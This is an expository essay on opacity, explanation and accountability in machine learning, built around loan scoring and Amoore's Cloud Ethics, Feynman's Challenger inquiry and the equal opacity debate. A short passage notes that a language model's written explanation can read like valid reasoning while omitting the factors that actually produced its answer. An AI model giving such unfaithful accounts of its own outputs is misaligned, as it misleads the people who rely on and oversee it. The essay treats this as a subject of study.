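# Opacity and Partial Accounts in Machine Learning: Whether Learned Models Can Explain Their Outputs

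## Opacity, explanation and accountability: the basic terms

In machine learning, a training procedure adjusts numbers in a piece of software, called weights, until the software's outputs fit a body of data. The result is a learned model. Banks use such models to score loan applicants, hospitals use them to read scans, border agencies use them to pick out travellers for questioning, and chatbots run on them. Nobody writes the rule that leads from input to output, and often nobody can work it out from the finished weights. Researchers call this opacity. A process is opaque to a person who does not know or cannot understand how it works.

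Opacity becomes a practical problem when somebody asks why a model produced a particular output. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about how well a learned model, or the people who build or use it, can answer that question, and about whether human decision-makers do any better. Much of the argument depends on the words "cause", "reason", "explanation" and "account", which writers use in different ways. The example of a refused loan is enough to show how these terms differ.

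### How a learned model produces a score

Suppose a lender's credit model gives an applicant a risk score of 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher score means default is more likely. The lender rejects everyone who scores above 0.60, so it rejects her.

A very small model could reach that number as follows. It takes in three facts about her, each scaled between 0 and 1: the share of her credit limit she is using (0.9), her income (0.5) and the time she has spent at her current address (0.2). It multiplies these by the weights 2, −1.4 and −2 and adds the results to get 1.8 − 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.7. A fixed formula, 1/(1 + e^−z), then converts any sum z to a number between 0 and 1, in this case 0.67.

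*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes step by step how training produces the weights. Developers choose the general form of the model, give it initial weights and run it on past borrowers whose outcomes they know. A loss function measures the error in each score. If a borrower who defaulted (a 1) received a score of 0.4, the squared loss is (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36. The learning algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the average loss, and the developers then test the result on borrowers they kept out of the training data. The weight of −2 for time at one address was therefore set by the algorithm, not by a person. People chose which facts to feed in, which past borrowers to learn from and what to count as an error. They also chose the 0.60 cut-off, which is an ordinary written rule.

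Anyone patient can follow a sum with three weights. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) classes such simple models as interpretable, meaning that a person with some expertise can understand them directly. A neural network repeats much the same operation, a weighted sum followed by a fixed formula, in layer after layer, and each layer's results feed the next. Such a network can have hundreds of millions of weights, as the political geographer Louise Amoore points out in *Doubtful Algorithms*, and its output is still a single number between 0 and 1. The applicant's 0.67 would look the same whichever kind of model produced it.

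### Where opacity comes from, and for whom

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell traced opacity to three sources, which call for different remedies.

One kind of opacity is secrecy, where a lender could tell an applicant how its score works but chooses not to. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, the law professors Cofone and Strandburg (2026) concentrate on this kind. They distrust the usual defences of secrecy, that rivals would copy the model or that applicants would game it. A lender who makes those arguments may also be hiding a biased or careless model. They add that people overstate the technical obstacle to disclosure, because the operator of even a very complicated model can disclose what data went into it and how its designers set it up.

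Burrell's next source of opacity is a lack of technical training. Giving the applicant the code and the weights does not help her unless she can read them or find someone who can.

The last is a mismatch between optimisation over a very large number of dimensions and the way people reason. Training finds a combination of inputs that lowers the loss, which need not match any concept that people have. In a large network, time at one address might raise the score for some applicants and lower it for others, depending on dozens of other inputs. An expert who can inspect every weight may still be unable to put the pattern into words. The amount of material to review is also an obstacle. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, note that developers may retrain a model within weeks, before anyone could finish reviewing the previous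 version. Stein and Raidl argue that some of this opacity may be irreducible, because the path that the weights take in training depends sensitively on their starting values and on the particular data, and a procedure without those sensitivities would no longer be the same kind of learning.

Only the mismatch is specific to learned models. Long before machine learning, companies kept secrets and specialists did work that other people couldn't understand. A hand-written program can grow too large for one person to follow, but someone chose each of its rules.

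Burrell's list covers where opacity comes from. The philosopher Vincent Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, adds that opacity is a relation between a system and a person, so whether the credit model is opaque depends on the person. He calls the opacity shallow when the bank could find out how the score arose but the applicant cannot, standard when the bank's own analysts do not know either, and deep when no analyst could know even with the best efforts. His example of deep opacity is a dataset that people believe to be anonymous, because nobody can know what some future method, or a combination with other data, might extract from it.

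Whether a model is clear enough depends on the purpose as much as the person. The applicant may want to know what to change before she applies again. A developer tracing an error wants to know which input caused it, and a regulator wants to know whether some group fares worse than others. A manager who cares only how often the scores are right can learn that from past loans and may find the model clear enough. Müller thinks people who demand transparency usually want only enough justification for the matter at hand, rather than full transparency, and want more when the stakes are high.

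### Cause, reason and justification

When the refused applicant asks "why?", she could be asking for any of three things.

She could want to know a cause of the refusal. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (Vaassen, 2022) uses a standard test from the philosophy of causation, on which one thing causally explains another if changing the first, while leaving the other causes alone, goes along with a change in the second or in its probability. In the small model above, lowering her credit use from 0.9 to 0.6 and keeping everything else fixed reduces the sum to 0.1 and the score to 0.52. The lender would then have approved her, so her credit use is a cause of the refusal. Raising her time at one address from 0.2 to 0.5 instead also brings the sum to 0.1, so that is a cause too. Her having applied at all is another cause, though not a useful one to mention. Knowing a cause in this sense does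 not require knowing the mechanism. Vaassen compares this to a volume switch, which people understand well without knowing the electronics behind it.

A reason is a consideration that somebody takes to count in favour of a decision. A loan officer has a reason if she refuses an applicant on the ground that people this close to their credit limit often default. Whether a learned model has reasons in this sense is contested, because many philosophers deny that present systems have the beliefs and goals that reasons require. The managers who settled on 0.60 certainly had reasons. Everyday speech and the law blur the difference between reasons and causes. Lenders in the United States must send a refused applicant a notice of the "principal reasons", and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine one bank's proposal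 to fill in such notices by ranking the inputs according to how much each contributed to the score. This procedure identifies causes, or estimates of causes, and the notice presents them as reasons.

A justification shows that the decision was acceptable by some standard to which others can hold the lender. Müller thinks this is mostly what people want when an institution turns them down. Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how a result came about (the context of discovery) and whether it stands up under legal and social norms (the context of justification). European consumer credit law requires lenders to rely on relevant and accurate information about a person's finances. Time at one address helped cause the refusal, but even a complete list of the weights would not settle whether it is one of her relevant financial circumstances. Conversely, her finances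 may amply justify a refusal that the model reached in a way nobody would defend.

An explanation must also be useful to the person who asked for it. In *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, Besold and Uckelman (2018) imagine a bank telling an applicant that the algorithm returned a "no". This answer is true and gives a cause, but it explains about as much as "because I said so" explains to a child. They argue that an explanation must be relevant to the purpose of the question, enable the hearer to act in a more informed way, and be at least approximately true.

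### Faithful and plausible explanations

Approximate truth is hard to ensure because the person hearing an explanation usually cannot check it. Suppose the refusal letter cites the applicant's short employment history. She finds this convincing because she changed jobs in the spring, but the model takes no input about employment. The explanation is plausible, meaning that a listener finds it convincing, but it is not faithful, because it does not match what produced the output. A letter citing her time at one address, which the model did use, would be faithful but would probably strike her as absurd.

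Researchers generally credit the distinction to a 2020 paper by Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg. It is separate from the question of whether the output was right, since a model can make a mistake and come with an explanation that faithfully describes how the mistake arose. According to *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a convincing explanation that does not reflect what drove the output is worse, because it can lead people to trust a wrong answer.

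Nobody can directly observe a large model's decision process and compare the explanation with it, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly, and the tests can disagree. Shanklin and colleagues discuss two common ones. An explanation passes on sufficiency if the score holds up when the evaluator keeps only the inputs it cites, and on comprehensiveness if the score falls when the evaluator removes those inputs. For example, a different credit model might return 0.67 for anybody who has a missed payment, an unpaid overdraft or both. An applicant has both, but her letter cites only the missed payment. If the evaluator keeps only that input, the score is still 0.67, so the letter passes on sufficiency. If the evaluator removes it, the overdraft keeps the score at 0.67, so the letter fails on comprehensiveness.

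Neither test is mistaken. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that requiring faithfulness alone leaves some choices open, and that the setting has to justify them: the notice's purpose, the form it must take and what the law requires of it. For an applicant who plans to clear the missed payment and apply again, comprehensiveness is clearly the test that matters, because her letter would lead her to fix something that would not change the decision. It is also ambiguous what an explanation should be faithful to. Shanklin and colleagues mean the model's behaviour on a given input, whereas *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) refers to the underlying reasoning process. Two models could score each applicant identically but compute the scores differently, so an explanation might be right about the behaviour and wrong about the computation.

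### Accounts and accountability

An account is any description of how and why an output came about. Accounts of a learned model's output come from a person, a model or an investigator.

- **The model's own words.** A credit model that emits only a number has none, but a language model that assesses loan files can also write a paragraph about its verdict. *State over Tokens* (2025) warns that such text can read like a valid derivation and still omit factors that affected the answer.
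- **A separate explanation tool.** This is software that probes the model after the fact and reports, for example, which inputs counted most.
- **An examination of the model's internals.** Researchers trace the computations themselves, in a field called interpretability. Their findings need checking too: *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses a method that describes a model's internal states in sentences, and notes that those sentences can be highly plausible and unfaithful.

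Any of these accounts may be partial, either because it omits some of what produced the output or because whoever gives it speaks from a particular standpoint. The lender's letter could easily be partial in both ways.

Accountability requires more than a full and faithful account. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gave the usual definition in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about European government. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. He writes "consequences" rather than "sanctions" because some effective forums, including many ombudsmen, have no formal power to punish. But consequences must be possible in his definition, because otherwise the actor is only providing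 information. For the same reason, he considers transparency insufficient. A lender could publish every weight in its model and remain unaccountable if no particular body were entitled to examine them and respond.

Bovens's actors are people and organisations, so in the credit case the actor is the lender, and the forum might be a court, a regulator or an ombudsman. Explanation is one part of their exchange, but a forum can also begin without one. Cofone and Strandburg propose that regulators look first at a model's error rates, and that large disparities between social groups should create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the lender would have to rebut. That first step does not require anyone to understand how the model reached any individual score.

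The main views differ on how much explanation anyone can reasonably demand. Amoore holds that opacity is an old problem that learned models only reveal, because no knower, human or machine, can give a complete and clear-sighted account of itself. Proponents of the equal opacity argument, including John Zerilli and colleagues, maintain that human decisions are as opaque as machine decisions, so asking more of machines than of people is a double standard. Others regard opacity as the result of design choices and want developers to build models that people can follow wherever a decision matters enough.

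## The view that no knower can give a full account of itself

Louise Amoore argues in *Doubt and the Algorithm* (2019), the published version of *Doubtful Algorithms*, that algorithms "illuminate the already present problem" of finding any human being who could give a clear-sighted account of her own actions. When a border agency or a bank cannot say why its model flagged somebody, people often complain that software has replaced an official who could have explained the decision, but Amoore thinks no official could ever have given a complete and transparent account from secure ground.

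Proponents of the equal opacity argument share Amoore's premise, but they object to a double standard, while Amoore (2020) worries that people will stop asking questions too soon. People who believe that a full account exists somewhere, in the source code or in the mind of a supervising human, tend to stop asking once they have something that looks like one. *Cloud Ethics* examines this problem in surgical robots, border control and the surveillance of protests.

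### Butler and Haraway

The claim about people comes from the philosopher Judith Butler's article *Giving an Account of Oneself* (2001), which Butler later expanded into a book. Suppose a loan officer refuses an applicant and he asks her why. She can say that he was close to his credit limit and that she is a cautious lender. If he asks how she became cautious, she can tell him about her parents and her first manager, but she can soon explain no further. Other people, a language and social rules shaped her before she could notice, and she cannot go back to observe it. Butler describes such an account as "haunted by that for which I have no definitive story".

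Butler does not offer this as an excuse, and it would make a poor one. Simmons (2006) explains why in *Giving an Account*, a review of the book. The officer depends on other people in ways she cannot fully trace, and that dependence is also why anyone can call on her to answer for herself. Butler regards it as an "indispensable resource for ethics". So the officer still owes the applicant an answer, and it has to cover more than her intentions, because in Butler's view nobody can give an account of herself without also accounting for the social conditions that formed her.

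The argument is about where a self comes from, so someone could accept it and still think that the officer can correctly report that the credit limit determined a particular decision.

Amoore takes the idea of situated knowledge from Donna Haraway, a historian and theorist of science. Haraway's 1988 article *Situated Knowledges* rejects the idea that an objective observer sees from nowhere in particular. Every observer has a body, instruments, training and a place in the world, and these affect what she can see. Haraway calls the alternative "embodied objectivity", so she is not saying that one view is as good as another. When an observer makes her position clear, people in other positions can compare her knowledge with their own.

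### From labelled data to a single number

Amoore then follows a risk score from the data to the decision and, at each step, points out a doubt that nobody can see in the final number.

Training starts from what computer scientists call ground truth, a set of examples whose labels the developers treat as correct. For a police facial recognition system, the labels may come from pieceworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The model learns to measure resemblance to these examples, so in Amoore's view it can only be true relative to them. She mentions an algorithm that predicts reoffending. If it gives a high score to a person who would not reoffend, the score still correctly measures how closely that person resembled the people in the data. Developers can then use the mistake to train the next version.

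This claim holds for one person at a time but is too strong for a population. If a model gives each of 100 people a 0.8 probability of reoffending and only 30 do, anyone with the records can show that the model is wrong, because it predicted about 80.

The next step is tuning. Amoore interviewed computer scientists who were building neural networks for border and immigration control. One told her that he "plays with" his networks. He would take an experimental version to the border team and test it against outputs they had specified. She describes the designers changing weights in a hidden layer (one between the input and the output) and watching whether the risk scores move towards the target. Developers more often change the data or the training settings and let the algorithm find new weights, but her point still holds. A small change of either kind can alter who gets stopped, and people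 arrive at it by trial and error.

Someone also has to decide how high a score must be to trigger an alarm. Amoore quotes a machine learning handbook by Ted Dunning and Ellen Friedman, who tell readers to experiment with an anomaly detector's sensitivity and to weigh finding everything unusual against the number of alarms they can respond to. Suppose 10,000 travellers arrive and officers would want to question 10 of them. With a threshold of 0.6, the system might flag 400 people, including 9 of the 10. With a threshold of 0.8, it might flag 40, including 5. If the airport has staff for only fifty interviews, the agency will choose 0.8, and the staffing budget will be the reason officers don't question a traveller who scores 0.7.

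In a conversation that the UNSW Centre for Ideas published as *Cloud Ethics*, Amoore imagines a police force scanning a protest and getting an output of 0.67 for somebody in the crowd. The system may have drawn on social media feeds as well as faces, and with other data or another threshold the police would have picked out other people. The officer who decides whether to stop someone sees the number but not the weights and thresholds behind it, so Amoore distrusts the usual safeguard of a "human in the loop", a person who approves each automated decision. Such systems also already involve many human decisions. For example, a model that advises police on whether to keep a suspect in custody is shaped by many thousands of earlier custody decisions and their outcomes.

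Finally, an institution acts on the number as though the doubts had been resolved. Amoore watched a company called Recorded Future pitch threat-detection software to government departments. The software classes an event as critical and displays "a human readable motivation for that judgement" so that officials can authorise action. Such an explanation makes it easier to act and harder to object, which is a good reason not to treat explanations as safeguards in themselves.

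Read as a probability, though, a score of 0.67 still leaves a one in three chance of a mistake. It does leave out doubts about the labels and the threshold, but it is treated as certain only when an agency writes a rule that officers must stop everyone above 0.60 and an officer obeys. People could write that rule differently. Amoore also generalises too far when she says that a neural network's final output must be a single value between 0 and 1. This is true of the risk scores she studied, but a language model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next.

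### The Challenger case

Amoore's main example of vanishing doubt is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which involved no machine learning. On 28 January 1986 the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven of its crew died. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of its solid-fuel booster rockets, and in the cold that morning a seal failed. The night before, engineers at Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous launch. It was about 29°F. In Amoore's reading, 24 earlier flights without a disaster had removed NASA managers' doubts about the launch, and their calculation left out what the engineers knew about eroded seals.

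The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident. NASA had put the chance of losing a mission at 1 in 100,000. In Amoore's retelling, Feynman asked the scientists responsible for the various components to each write the probability of failure on a slip of paper. The seal engineers put it at 1 in 25 and the engine specialists at 1 in 200, and nobody came near NASA's figure. Amoore sees the slips as partial accounts at their best, because each records what people knew from handling one part of the machine, and together they reopened the question of how likely a failure was after NASA's figure had closed it.

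Feynman's own writings tell it differently. Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the commission's report, collected estimates that came from several places:

| Who made the estimate | What might fail | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| NASA management | The shuttle; also its main engines alone | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | The main engines | 1 in 10,000 |
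| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | The main engines | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | The main engines | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| The range safety officer, from past flights | A solid-fuel rocket | 1 in 25 |
| Feynman | The shuttle | About 1 in 100 |

The 1 in 25 comes from Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, not from seal engineers. He counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature rockets, and that special care could bring it below 1 in 100. Feynman did hand out slips of paper, but he recalls in *An Outsider's Inside View of the Challenger Inquiry* (1988) that he gave them to three engineers and one manager, and asked only about the engines. The engineers all answered about 1 in 200. The manager wrote that he could not quantify it, then said he was 100 per cent confident, and when questioned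 changed his answer to 1 in 100,000.

Amoore gets other details wrong too. She writes that the O-ring broke apart in front of the audience after Feynman took it out of a glass of iced water. Feynman says only that the cold rubber had no resilience when he squeezed it. The seal needed resilience because the gap in the joint widened within a fraction of a second at launch. She writes that the commission derided and rejected his account, but he says that its members all came to agree with it. She also writes that he refused to sign the final report. He threatened to refuse over a late recommendation that the nation keep supporting NASA, but signed after his colleagues turned it into a closing remark with milder wording. The commission did not hide the history of the seals either. Physics Today described a chapter of its report that traced the fault to 1977, when two NASA engineers urged a redesign.

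Most of these slips do little harm. The one about the 1 in 25 does more, because Amoore presents the probabilities as something the engineers felt, and says that Feynman wanted to dramatise how incalculable the risk was rather than correct NASA's figure. Feynman does correct it in the appendix. He argues that unless the true risk was minute, flights would show troubles and near failures, and standard statistical methods could then give a reasonable estimate. His own estimate was of the order of 1 per cent. NASA flew 135 shuttle missions before the programme ended in 2011 and lost two, including Challenger, or 1.5 per cent. Every account Feynman collected was incomplete, but their estimates of the risk differed by a factor of a thousand or more, and some were nearly right.

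Amoore could have found better support elsewhere in Feynman's reports. NASA had a mathematical model of how hot gas eroded the O-rings, in which erosion rose with heat to the power of 0.58. The modellers chose 0.58 because it gave the nearest fit to data on a similar material, and some measurements were double what the fitted curve predicted. Officials trusted the model anyway. On an earlier flight the gas had eroded a ring to a depth of a third of its radius, and since a ring in a test had failed only when cut to a depth of a full radius, they claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the designers had never meant the rings to erode at all, so any erosion was a warning. This is very close to what Amoore says about learned models, because in both cases people act on a fitted result without seeing how scattered the data were.

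Feynman also came across a good illustration of Haraway's point about position. A manager at the Kennedy Space Center said he had reprimanded the booster assembly crew for exceeding the permitted pressure while squeezing a rocket section back into a round shape. When Feynman talked to the crew, he found that they had followed the manual exactly, and that one of its steps raised the pressure above the manual's own limit. The workers had noticed plenty of other problems, but they had to report them in writing, and many of them did not know how to write a good memo.

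Feynman and Amoore disagree about who was responsible for the launch decision. Amoore assigns it to a "posthuman composite of algorithms", meaning a mixture of people, procedures and calculations with no single author. Feynman reports that Thiokol's engineers never changed their minds, but that a manager there did after someone told him to put on his "management hat" instead of his engineering hat. Procedures and past numbers no doubt made this easier for him, but an identifiable person still changed the answer.

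### Partial accounts in place of transparency

Amoore doubts that the black box contains a clear-sighted account, so she does not ask anyone to open it. Her ethics "begins with the opacity, partiality, and illegibility of all forms of giving an account", a line that McElroy, in a review also titled *Cloud Ethics*, treats as central to the book. She wants partial accounts of a system's conditions of emergence, meaning the circumstances in which it came to work as it does. She writes of calling on the algorithm to give these accounts, but in practice people have to give them.

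For the refused loan applicant, this would mean asking less about how she came to score 0.67 and more about how the lender came to have a system in which 0.67 meant refusal. She could ask which past borrowers the model learned from, which kinds of people the lender had never served, and who decided how many missed payments make a default. If the managers considered a cut-off of 0.70, which would have given her the loan, she could also ask why they rejected it. The novelist John Fowles wrote about how rejected alternatives leave a trace on a story, and Amoore wants people to pay the same attention to the versions of a model that its designers discarded.

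She wants them to ask at many points because one person's data affects what happens to another. When a government uses an algorithm to sort visa applicants into clusters, each application it grants helps set the boundary of the safe group, and somebody else will fall outside it. Explaining that person's refusal only from their own file leaves out the effect of the other applications.

The British Home Office used an algorithm to sort visa applications, and the law firm Foxglove established that its use of nationality data breached the Equality Act. Foxglove succeeded in getting some of the input data removed. Amoore calls interventions like this necessary but insufficient, since a model can learn to make much the same distinction from the inputs that remain. She is right, and this is probably the most practical point in her argument, because it means somebody has to keep examining a model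 after lawyers have dealt with the obvious input. Yet Foxglove could bring the challenge only because it knew that nationality was an input. This partial account of the algorithm was ordinary disclosure, which Amoore tends to treat as part of the approach she is leaving behind.

Amoore raises another difficulty herself. Feynman could ask engineers how likely an engine was to fail, but she asks whether anyone could have computer scientists write down the probability that their piece of a machine learning system will fail, when its errors are used to train the next version. A single weight has no failure rate of its own. The article leaves the question open, and in the UNSW conversation Amoore says she never intended the book to set out a political project. She hoped readers would find uses for the idea, and mentions artists who have written to her about making works that show how fragile a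 model's output is.

### The 2021 review forum

In 2021, Andrew Dwyer and Nathaniel O'Grady collected five responses to the book *Cloud Ethics*, including their own, in a review forum of the same name. The reviewers admired the book, and several asked what people could do with it.

Emily Gilbert, a geographer at the University of Toronto, wrote that the argument seems to "shy away from holding to account the effects of algorithms" while focusing on their design. Taking military uses as her test, she argued that armies do not stop investing in algorithms when they learn that these are partial and unruly. If anything, the unruliness attracts them, because it comes with the promise of new capabilities and the fear that a rival will develop them first. She also found it unclear how anyone taking this approach would address racial bias.

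In her reply, Amoore accepts that who must answer for harm is a fundamental question. She argues that looking for partial accounts gives people more places to raise it. She points to the Google employees who protested against Project Maven, a military programme that used image recognition. She thinks the protest was necessary, but it drew a line between war and commerce that left other work on the acceptable side. One example is Dex-Net, a system that recognises three-dimensional objects and was funded by both Google and the US Department of Defense. Protesters who blame one project may miss the same techniques spreading through others that seem harmless.

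That explains why one target is too few, but not where a person harmed by an algorithm should take her complaint. Adding more targets could make this worse, since a thousand contributors can all blame one another. In Bovens's terms, partial accounts give a forum something to ask about, but the forum and the consequences have to come from elsewhere. The Challenger inquiry had both. Feynman recalls Rogers warning the commissioners to be careful with the witnesses because their careers depended on the commission.

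Amoore argues that no single author stands behind an algorithm. Pip Thornton, of the University of Edinburgh, replied that capital has taken the author's place, and that any ethics of these systems must deal with the firms that own and profit from them. Amoore concedes that she does not make technology companies a primary site of accountability, but says the situation is more serious than a few powerful gatekeepers. When Amazon's cloud division suspended police use of its facial recognition software, she thought people should first ask which other forms of recognition would spread behind this appearance of accountability.

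Thornton could agree with all of that. If a moratorium is only for show, people have a reason to demand more from Amazon. A company could also use the idea that all knowers are opaque to make its own secrecy look like part of the human condition. Amoore has a partial defence in a footnote to the article, where she observes that researchers discuss most algorithms openly in journals at the experimental stage, years before anyone makes them proprietary. An outsider can therefore learn a good deal about the methods from journals, but not which data a particular lender used or where it set the cut-off.

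Till Straube, a geographer in Frankfurt, raised a more conceptual objection. Amoore writes that doubt is "felt, lived, and sensed" as an algorithm learns through its relations with the world, and Straube asked what body she had in mind. Amoore didn't answer this in her reply, which discusses embodiment but mentions only the bodies of people who live with the weight of algorithmic decisions. This leaves a gap in the comparison between people and machines, because Butler and Haraway were writing about beings with bodies, upbringings and places in a society. A trained model has a history in its data and its designers' choices, so the idea of conditions of emergence applies to it well enough, but the idea of felt doubt doesn't unless someone can say who or what feels it.

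O'Grady asked whether doubt itself deserves the scrutiny that Amoore applies to algorithms, since people live with doubt in such different ways. The Challenger case supports his point. The night before the launch, the managers said the evidence linking cold to seal damage was incomplete because damage had also occurred on warmer flights, and they therefore left temperature out of the decision. Their doubts let the launch go ahead, but the engineers had doubts that would have stopped it, so praising doubt in general does not help anyone choose between them.

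### Incomplete accounts and situated accounts

Amoore's core argument is that no person or algorithm can give a complete and clear-sighted account, so accountability should not depend on one. This is plausible. In her reply to the forum, she goes further and says that algorithms cannot be made accountable "as such", which follows only if accountability requires a clear-sighted account. Few people who ask for explanations want that much. She names "explainable" algorithms and the opened black box as examples of the clear-sighted account she thinks impossible. But a letter that correctly lists the two inputs that counted most against an applicant is an explanation, though an incomplete one.

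Incomplete accounts can also differ greatly in quality. A refusal letter that cites the applicant's credit use and one that cites her employment history both leave out nearly everything, but the second is false, because the model never received her employment history. Amoore relies on such differences too, since she plainly thinks the engineers' estimates were better than the managers', but she does not say by what standard. Feynman compared estimates with the record of past flights, checked whether the rules for passing a component had loosened over the years, and looked at how people tested their own work. By these standards he rated the shuttle's flight software highly. It had more than 250,000 lines of code, and a separate group tested each new version as a suspicious customer would. If Butler is right, none of those programmers could have given a full account of herself, but they were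 still much harder to fool than the people who approved the O-rings.

Amoore moves within a paragraph between Butler's sense of "partial", which is incomplete, and Haraway's, which is situated. This makes it easy to miss that an account can be both complete and situated. Anyone can give a complete account of the arithmetic in the small credit model with three weights, but the choice of past borrowers and the cut-off still reflect the lender's position and interests. Similarly, Ullian's count covered the whole record of past flights, but he made it as the officer who had to decide whether the shuttle should carry explosive charges in case it fell towards a city.

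Incomplete and situated accounts also need different remedies. When an account is incomplete, someone can supply what is missing, or at least identify it. An account remains situated however much detail is added, so people need to know who is giving it and to hear from others in different positions, as Feynman did when he went to find the assembly crew. He thought his own position helped him because other commissioners had ties to NASA or the Air Force, while he had no employer who could make trouble for him.

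Amoore treats the word "bias" in a similar way. In the UNSW conversation, she recalls noticing that computer scientists used it for the weights in a model, without which the model could learn nothing. She concludes that there will never be an unbiased algorithm. Every model does have to favour some signals over others, but an investigator can separately measure whether it treats one group of people worse than another, and by how much. Straube recognised this play on double meanings as part of Amoore's technique, and Amoore agrees that she looks for ways to unsettle familiar terms. She noticed something real about how engineers talk by using this technique, but it is risky in an argument.

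Every account is partial, because everyone speaks from a particular position, so calling one account "partial" may be mistaken for a finding about that account. This does not mean that all accounts leave out the same amount, or that what they leave out could not have been included. A lender that withholds its training data, for example, has omitted something it could have supplied.

Amoore could answer that the two meanings belong together, because where people stand affects what they leave out. Feynman suspected this of NASA's managers, who needed Congress to keep funding the shuttle and may have preferred not to hear about its faults. But he could make that case only after he had used the flight records, test results and engineers' estimates to put together a more complete account than the managers'.

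## The dispute over whether people and models are opaque in the same way

Like Amoore, John Zerilli and colleagues (2019) think that people cannot fully explain what they do, but in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* they use this idea to defend machines. They worry that governments will keep useful models out of courts, hospitals and banks by demanding explanations that no judge, doctor or loan officer has ever had to give. Uwe Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, named this the equal opacity argument and tried to refute it, and other philosophers have also attacked it.

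### The argument and its premises

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. When people explain a decision, they give practical reasons: what they believed, what they wanted and which considerations weighed most. These reasons do not reveal the mental process behind the decision, and they often misdescribe it.
2. Courts, employers and the public accept practical reasons anyway, even for decisions as serious as a prison sentence.
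3. Software can supply explanations of the same kind for a learned model's outputs.
4. How much explanation a decision requires depends on what is at stake, and not on whether a person or a machine makes it.
5. Therefore a learned model should come with practical reasons, and regulators should not treat an account of its "innards" as the ideal.

Zerilli and colleagues support the first premise with psychological research and examples from lending and the courts. They quote a researcher who says that human credit checkers rely largely on the first few seconds and on how much they like the applicant, so a well-groomed young man has a better chance than an unshaven one. A sentencing judge can report how much weight she gave each factor in the statute, but not how her brain arrived at those weights. A judge who has already decided which outcome is fair may also search for a precedent that can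 be made to support it.

The idea of a level of explanation comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguishes between explaining something by its physics, by its design, and by the beliefs and desires that make sense of its behaviour. He calls the last of these taking the intentional stance. If Mary stays in on a Saturday night, her friends want to hear that she overspent last week and is saving for a house. A catalogue of her brain states would be far longer and help them less. Zerilli and colleagues think an official's decision has the same form as Mary's but involves more beliefs.

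They also think software can already produce something comparable. In their examples, taken from Reuben Binns and colleagues, a driver misses an insurer's lowest price. The insurer could tell her how strongly her mileage and night driving counted against her, or that she would have qualified if she had done no more than 10 per cent of her driving at night. It could also describe a similar past customer who later had an accident.

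Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right to an explanation and disagree only about its form. They criticize a 2018 report in which a committee of the British House of Lords said that nobody should deploy a system with a substantial impact on a person's life unless it could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions, even if this delayed the use of neural networks. They accept that a stricter standard for machines might be right where machines could be much more accurate and less discriminatory than people. They also want regular performance checks wherever the stakes are high, as in parole or medical screening.

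Zerilli and colleagues would hold machines only to the standard of transparency that people can meet, whereas Amoore rejects transparency as the basis of responsibility for both people and machines. A letter that correctly told the refused loan applicant that her credit use counted most would satisfy Zerilli and colleagues, but Amoore would still ask who set the cut-off and which past borrowers the model had learned from. Both hold that people are opaque, but in different senses. Amoore draws on Butler's argument about how a self is formed, while Zerilli and colleagues mean the mental process behind a single decision, and psychologists can test how well people report on that process.

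### London's argument from medicine

Alex London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, made a related argument about medicine in the same year. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without being certain how it works. When a patient differs from the people in the clinical trials, doctors adjust the treatment using judgement they often cannot put into words.

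London adds that trust in explanations has hurt people. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because a theory of breast cancer implied that removing more tissue would make recurrence less likely, until trials showed that the theory was false. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease, but researchers stopped one trial in people at high risk of lung cancer early because participants who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed cancer and died more often than those who did not. London concludes that where causal knowledge is limited, careful testing matters more than explanation, and that choosing a less accurate model because it is simpler puts patients at risk.

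London's position goes further than the equal opacity argument, because London would use a well-tested medical model that came with no reasons, while Zerilli and colleagues want a model to provide them. A team whose work The Psychologist reported makes a similar argument about decisions in general, and objects to holding more accurate algorithms to a higher standard than people whom "we delude ourselves to understand". The magazine's writer replied that this argument depends heavily on the algorithms being "more accurate", which has to be shown separately for hiring, healthcare and punishment.

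The comparison with drugs is weak because diagnostic models are usually tested differently. In a drug trial, researchers give people the drug and see what happens to them. Developers usually test a diagnostic model by comparing its outputs with the labels on old records, which does not show what will happen to patients once doctors act on those outputs.

Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, collects evidence that this gap is large. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, participants working alone correctly judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive 55.5 per cent of the time. With advice from a system that was right 86 per cent of the time, their accuracy was 53.9 per cent, because they usually kept their own answer when the system disagreed. People can also rely on a system too much. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave professional recruiters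 software of varying quality, and those with the more accurate version did worse overall than those with a weaker one, apparently because they stopped making an effort.

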